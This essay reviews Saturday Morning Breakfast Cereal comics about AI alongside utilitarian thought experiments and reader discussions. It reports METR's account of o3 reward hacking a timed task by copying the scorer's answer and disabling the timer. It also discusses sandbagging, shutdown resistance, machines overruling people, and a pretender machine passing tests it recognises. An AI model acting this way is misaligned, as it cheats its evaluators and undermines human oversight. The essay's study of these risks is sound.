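The fiercest dispute was about consistency. In 2007 Yudkowsky had asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. That number is 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, in a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. Yudkowsky preferred the torture, since tiny harms to enough people add up to more than any one life can contain. A LessWrong reader called Thomas held that anyone who accepts this must also accept Felix, because if enough specks can outweigh one person's torture, enough of Felix's joy can outweigh everyone's slavery.

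At least two participants said they accepted the torture and rejected Felix. Another reader showed that each combination of answers follows from some simple rule:

| Rule | Torture or specks? | Serve Felix? |
|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | Torture | No |
| The minority wins | Specks | Yes |
| The highest average wins | Torture | Yes |
| The best-off worst person wins | Specks | No |

Thomas tried to remove the majority from the problem by imagining a single person who lives for 3^^^3 years and must choose between a speck every year and fifty years of torture. That defeats the first rule, but there is a better way to distinguish the two cases. Yudkowsky's answer requires harms to add up without limit across *people*, while Felix's empire requires benefits to add up without limit within *one person*. Somebody who caps how much each person can contribute, but not how many people count,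 can choose the torture and still free Felix's slaves. Thomas was right only about those who add up pleasure with neither cap, and several of his opponents said that they cared about satisfying preferences rather than producing pleasure, or gave Felix's extra happiness no weight.

### Scores in practice

One reader remarked that the computer's worst solutions are easy to think of if you know what a Soviet factory would do to exceed its five-year plan. AI systems now exploit their tests in similar ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a clear case in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It had asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a piece of code run faster, and a scoring program checked the output and timed the run. o3's code found the correct answer already stored in the scoring program and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the clock wait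 for the processor to finish. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended this kind of cheating, and it answered no every time.

The Felix strip correctly shows that a number meant to represent what people want can go up while they get nothing they want, and that a machine may keep raising it even when it can detect this. But the strip's computer faithfully pursues a goal that somebody wrote down, whereas nobody programmed o3 to fool the clock. OpenAI trained o3 partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high score, so training can reinforce a trick that gets a high score along with honest work. A better definition of happiness would be enough to make Felix's computer free the slaves, but the developers of a trained model would also have to find out whether it learned the definition they wrote.

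## Kind, petty and worshipped machines, 2013 to 2026

The computer that makes everybody serve Felix has a goal but no feelings about the people it puts to work. Some of Weinersmith's later machines do have feelings about people, and a few take over jobs that used to belong to God. On 8 August 2013 the technology blog 404 Tech Support described that day's strip as swapping the roles of humans and technology "with fatal results". In June 2014 SelfAwarePatterns shared another strip under the title "Surpassing the Turing test in order to assess moral standing". In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. Moral standing concerns what people might owe the machine, a question seldom raised in killer-robot stories.

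### Robots with finer feelings

In comic number 3689, from March 2015, a robot and a human compare horror films. The robot uses the term "existential claustrophobia" for losing one's empathy with all life and then one's link to the cloud. According to SMBC Wiki, the human answers that people have a horror genre too, in which everyone turns into robots, and that it goes badly because "they all develop similar personalities and work together in unison". The robot asks how such a species ever invented advanced computing. In the hovertext, robot romantic comedies are about couples who easily find their perfect mate, and the audience laughs at the thought of doing that without a digital brain.

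The robot is frightened by more or less an ordinary human life, in which a person feels for a few others and dies when one brain dies, while the human is frightened by more or less an ordinary robot life. The robot seems the nicer of the two until the bonus panel, where it makes a note to itself to kill them all.

If the robot is the one making the note, this could be pettiness, a death sentence over somebody's taste in films. But empathy with all life doesn't have to favor humans. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and a machine that felt as much for a chicken as for a farmer might make the same note without spite. Nothing in the dialogue suggests that Weinersmith had chickens in mind, but "kind" leaves open whom the machine is kind to, and a superintelligence with wide enough sympathy could be bad for us.

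Another strip, "Align", also treats harmony as something humans are bad at. Its hovertext is a proposal to invent new bigotries faster than "they can learn to live in harmony", where "they" are presumably the machines. If alignment meant copying human values exactly as they are, a machine that outgrew our prejudices would count as misaligned, and its engineers would have to keep giving it new ones. Hardly anyone who works on alignment wants that. They would like the machine to keep the good values and drop the bad ones, which requires someone to decide which are which.

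### Heaven and Hell as computing services

In Weinersmith (2017), a *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* comic, a child asks, "Mommy, is there a robot heaven?" The mother says there absolutely is. She explains that the robot's mind is a copy of an original piece of software, an abstract pattern that many objects can embody. The robot gathers a small number of its own memories, which are stored on a distant server. When it breaks down, the memories remain in the cloud "in a state of timeless existence" until, perhaps, the robot is reborn somewhere else. She finds in this "a pragmatism so exquisite that it verges on the sacred". The child, impressed, asks whether there is a people heaven, and the mother laughs and laughs.

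GoComics ran the strip on 17 January 2017, but SelfAwarePatterns had already shared it on 17 January 2016 in *SMBC: Robot heaven*.

Apart from its tone, the mother's account describes a company's backup policy: install the standard software, save the user's data elsewhere, and restore it to a new machine when the old one fails. None of this has to be taken on faith, but it offers less than the heaven a believer expects, because a memory on a server isn't thinking or enjoying anything while the robot is between bodies. The arrangement is closer to reincarnation after a long wait. It also explains the second half of the robot horror film, since a robot that loses its connection to the cloud loses its chance of being restored.

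The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns concluded that if humans are organic machines, something like robot heaven might work for us too, and "we might someday build heaven". But the mother's first sentence is false of people, because nobody keeps an original copy of a human mind. A scanner would have to read the whole pattern out of a living or recently dead brain, and the person who wakes up from the scan might be a new person with the dead one's memories. The robot can dismiss this worry because it was a copy to begin with. One reader of the post wanted to compare Unix operating systems with Thomas Aquinas's model of human thought.

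In Weinersmith's August 2019 strip set at Google, AI turns out to be work done by damned souls in Hell. Language Log's *Where the magic happens* (2019) called this an idea about AI that is "obvious in retrospect but seems to be new". Readers pointed to similar ideas in earlier fiction. One cited Vinge's 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, in which a neurological treatment called Focus turns people into tireless assistants, so that users speaking into a headset seem to be talking to an AI. Another mentioned Charles Stross's Laundry novels, where programmers bind demons to do this sort of work.

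A third reader thought the joke already existed as Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, which people around the world do for pennies each. Sending the tasks to Hell, he wrote, would mean caring "only an angstrom less" about the workers than customers do now, and the practice would be just as immoral if the workers were AIs. His complaint about hidden labour is fair, but the Hell strip would describe a chatbot's training more accurately than its service. People write examples and rate answers while a company trains the model, which then produces its answers without a person behind each one.

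In the hovertext, Amazon later conquers Heaven, "and we got The Cloud". Amazon rents out a large share of the world's servers, and the robots in the heaven strip must store their memories on someone's servers. The owner of those servers can raise the price or switch the robots' heaven off.

### A preacher and a slacker

In July 2024, Language Log's *Another meme collision* (2024) shared that day's strip, one of the religious jokes, and recommended "anything by Ray Kurzweil", the inventor who has spent decades forecasting the singularity. In the hovertext, Weinersmith wishes he had "just taken this job instead of joking about it". One commenter thought language models could easily replace preachers, because hallucinations, the confident fabrications these models are known for, are "a feature, not a bug" in preaching. Another, Benjamin Orsatti, answered that a model lacks the training data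 because AI can't pray.

Philip Taylor then had ChatGPT write a sermon against fornication, followed by one that quoted only the King James Bible and another in Latin. Orsatti compared the results to a bland five-paragraph school essay and said that a real sermon is inspired, while these were "sieved". When somebody asked how many of America's roughly 500,000 clergy could outwrite ChatGPT, he said about 499,988.

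Orsatti was more worried about what happens outside church. Children will ask a chatbot questions because they want answers, and he hoped that people would know a "useful index" from a "source of ultimate truth". Taylor asked why the next generation would be worse at judging this than the present one. Another reader expected practice to make people more sceptical, just as years of watching special effects had taught him to spot them. Whoever is right, a machine is more likely to take over some of a god's authority by answering questions than by sitting on a temple altar, because people can come to accept a machine's answers on everything without thinking of it as divine.

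The AI in the strip of 12 June 2026 has smaller ambitions. The joke is about *Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. He explained this by evolution, which had refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning for only a very short time. Folding a shirt feels easy to us only because our ancestors used their hands for so long.

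In Language Log's *More on Moravec's Paradox* (2026), a reader called Drew Gibson explained Weinersmith's joke about why AI seems bad at chores. It can do them perfectly well, but it acts like a lazy man who pretends to be hopeless at housework until his partner stops asking. A man in the strip makes an innocent remark about the paradox, and the woman recognises the pretence at once because she has seen it so often. The hovertext adds that all those videos of AI failing to fold laundry are hilarious once you realise this. Another reader remembered a college flatmate who claimed not to know how to wash dishes. A third protested that AI had managed protein folding "when you wanted to".

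This is surely wrong about laundry robots, which improve gradually as engineers give them more data and better hands. A robot that was shirking would have to fake that progress too. But researchers do worry about *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. If a machine wasn't trying, a low score doesn't show that it can't do the task. The protein-folding reader used one of the few available checks, looking for a similar task that the machine does well. The check doesn't work here, because predicting a protein's shape requires no hands.

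### Chatbots and overlords in 2026

Chatbots have changed the vocabulary of the strips. Liberman (2026), in *PhD-level intelligence?*, shared one from May whose title was a phrase AI companies had used to advertise their models. Weinersmith admitted in the hovertext that people in the field had probably been making the same joke "verbatim for 20 years". The phrase is older than that, since a reader found it in what was probably a 1994 advertisement for a program that finds software bugs. From 28 August to 21 October, Weinersmith published at least nine strips tagged "ai", about one every six days. In the hovertext of the last, *Future*, he asks how long it will be until each of "these" can be "one-shotted", chatbot slang for getting a finished result from a single prompt. He also called a strip of 8 October "Prompt", the same title as the malicious-compliance strip in August. In the October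 strip's hovertext, somebody remembers believing in this "with all our hearts" at art school.

Other hovertexts from these weeks are more about work and money. *All Right* (2026) mentions a man with one week to live who is at least glad of the salary. In *Gates* (2026), Weinersmith wonders whether the price of chips has reduced conspiracies, presumably those in which Bill Gates puts microchips in vaccines.

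But the distant superintelligence still appears in Weinersmith's comics. In the hovertext of *Wants* (4 August 2026), somebody assures a robot overlord that he, for one, does not have a fetish for robot overlords. This is a variation on a line from *The Simpsons*, in which a newsreader hastily welcomes the giant ants he believes have conquered Earth. The speaker in September's *Paradox* insists that he was on the machines' side all along. Both speakers try to flatter a power they cannot resist, much as frightened people have always treated gods and kings. *Philosophy*, from March 2026, combined the old subject with the new one. According to its hovertext, all apocalypses are good for philosophers, but this one is best "for language analysis".

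Hovertexts are often off the subject of their panels, so they are only a rough guide to what the strips are about. They suggest that chatbots became a target alongside the overlords rather than replacing them. Some older thought experiments have also returned. In *Experience* (28 August 2026), Weinersmith noted with some surprise that it had become "Experience Machine month". Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in the same 1974 book as the utility monster. It would give its user a complete and convincing experience of any life he liked while he floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse it because they want to do things, not just experience doing them.

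### Would it be a nice god?

Weinersmith's *Specify* (3 October 2026) is tagged "god" and "ethics" but not "ai". In its hovertext, he predicts that all these jokes about how hard it is "to operationalize good values" will be really funny once the T-1000s start rolling out. The T-1000 is the liquid-metal assassin in *Terminator 2*. Operationalising a value means turning it into something one can measure or check, which is a problem both for a god who hands down commandments and for an engineer who writes a machine's goals.

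Some people hope that the engineers will succeed. Wait But Why (2015), a blog essay that introduced many readers to superintelligence, described such a machine as an all-powerful god on Earth and asked whether it would be nice. A nice one might cure diseases, end poverty and put off death for as long as people liked. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, which adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains why anyone should worry and what a hard takeoff is, and only at the end discusses what could make the machine safe and beneficial.

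Critics also use the comparison with God. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, attacks the argument that a hyperintelligent machine would pursue its own goals by manipulating people or using their bodies as raw material. He regards belief in such a machine as a religion for people who think they have none, because they expect to build a God instead of believing in one. The religion scholar Robert Geraci had made a more detailed case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that the popular books of Kurzweil and of Moravec, who noticed the paradox, follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the saved receive new bodies.

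This should make believers suspicious of their own enthusiasm. It doesn't show whether the machine is possible, because a prediction can resemble a religious one and still come true. World of Weird Things' *when machines won’t need us anymore* (2025) makes a different complaint, which also applies to the overlord jokes. Even when people imagine a robot rebellion, they flatter themselves that they would be the superior machine's obvious enemy. Silicon Valley might get its digital god and find that the god wants nothing to do with it. Praying to such a machine or assuring it of one's loyalty would be useless. Its indifference could still be dangerous if it wanted the same land or electricity as we do.

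Even if engineers could give the machine any values they chose, they would have to decide whose values to use. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and that it should act where those improved wishes agree. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. It would keep the programmers from writing in their own opinions, and it offers a way out of the absurdity in "Align", because people who knew more might drop their bigotries. But only the machine could work out the improved wishes, and they might not agree. The machine might tell a devout man that he would have given up his religion if he had known more. He couldn't check the claim, and he might not accept that the person who gave up the religion was a better version of himself.

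Another approach is to build machines that want only to serve, so that nobody has to write down the values of all humanity. SelfAwarePatterns' *SMBC on what separates humans from machines* (2019) recommends this in response to a strip from that April. It argues that humans intensely desire to survive, and that machines won't unless we design them to. A machine with that desire would be a slave, but one that wants to be a tool would lose nothing by serving.

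One reader answered that something like a survival instinct already exists. YouTube's recommendation algorithms adapt to work better, which leads people to make more of them. The algorithms rely on humans to reproduce them, as a plant relies on insects, and the videos are like a flower's petals. The blogger replied that this is only pursuit of a goal, and that YouTube wouldn't care if Google replaced it with something else. That is true of YouTube, but a machine that could plan might resist being switched off even if it had never wanted to live, because it couldn't serve anybody once it was off.

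The same discussion produced a good example of designed kindness, a robot that looks after an old person and makes sure she takes her pills. The blogger wanted it to put her first, never get bored and never decide it would be happier with someone else. But if she refuses the pills, a devoted robot could remind her, hide them in her soup or hold her down. Devotion alone doesn't determine which it will do, so the robot also needs to respect her refusal, even when it is right about the pills.

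With a superintelligence this would come up constantly. Suppose a city decides 80 of every 100 questions well, and the machine would decide 95 well. If the machine overrules the city whenever they disagree, the citizens get 15 more good decisions, but their votes no longer change anything. Many people might accept the exchange, since they already let pilots and surgeons make decisions for them. But they can change their surgeon, and they would still have a say in running the city only if they could take power back from the machine after a bad year.

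They would also want to know beforehand that the machine was kind, and good behaviour may not be enough to show it. Suppose a laboratory thinks a new machine is equally likely to be kind or only pretending, and tests it with a series of separate temptations. A kind machine always passes. If a pretender would pass only half the time, ten passes in a row leave less than one chance in a thousand that the machine is pretending. But if a pretender would recognise 99 tests out of 100 and fail only the other one, ten passes raise the chance that the machine is kind from 50% to about 52.5%, and a hundred passes raise it to about 73%. If a pretender would recognise every test, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the machine passes.

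The woman in the Moravec strip does better than the laboratory because she doesn't rely on the AI's performance. She has lived with people who had a reason to pretend, and she recognises the reason. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so its makers would have to find its reasons by examining how it works inside, and be sure it could not disguise those too.
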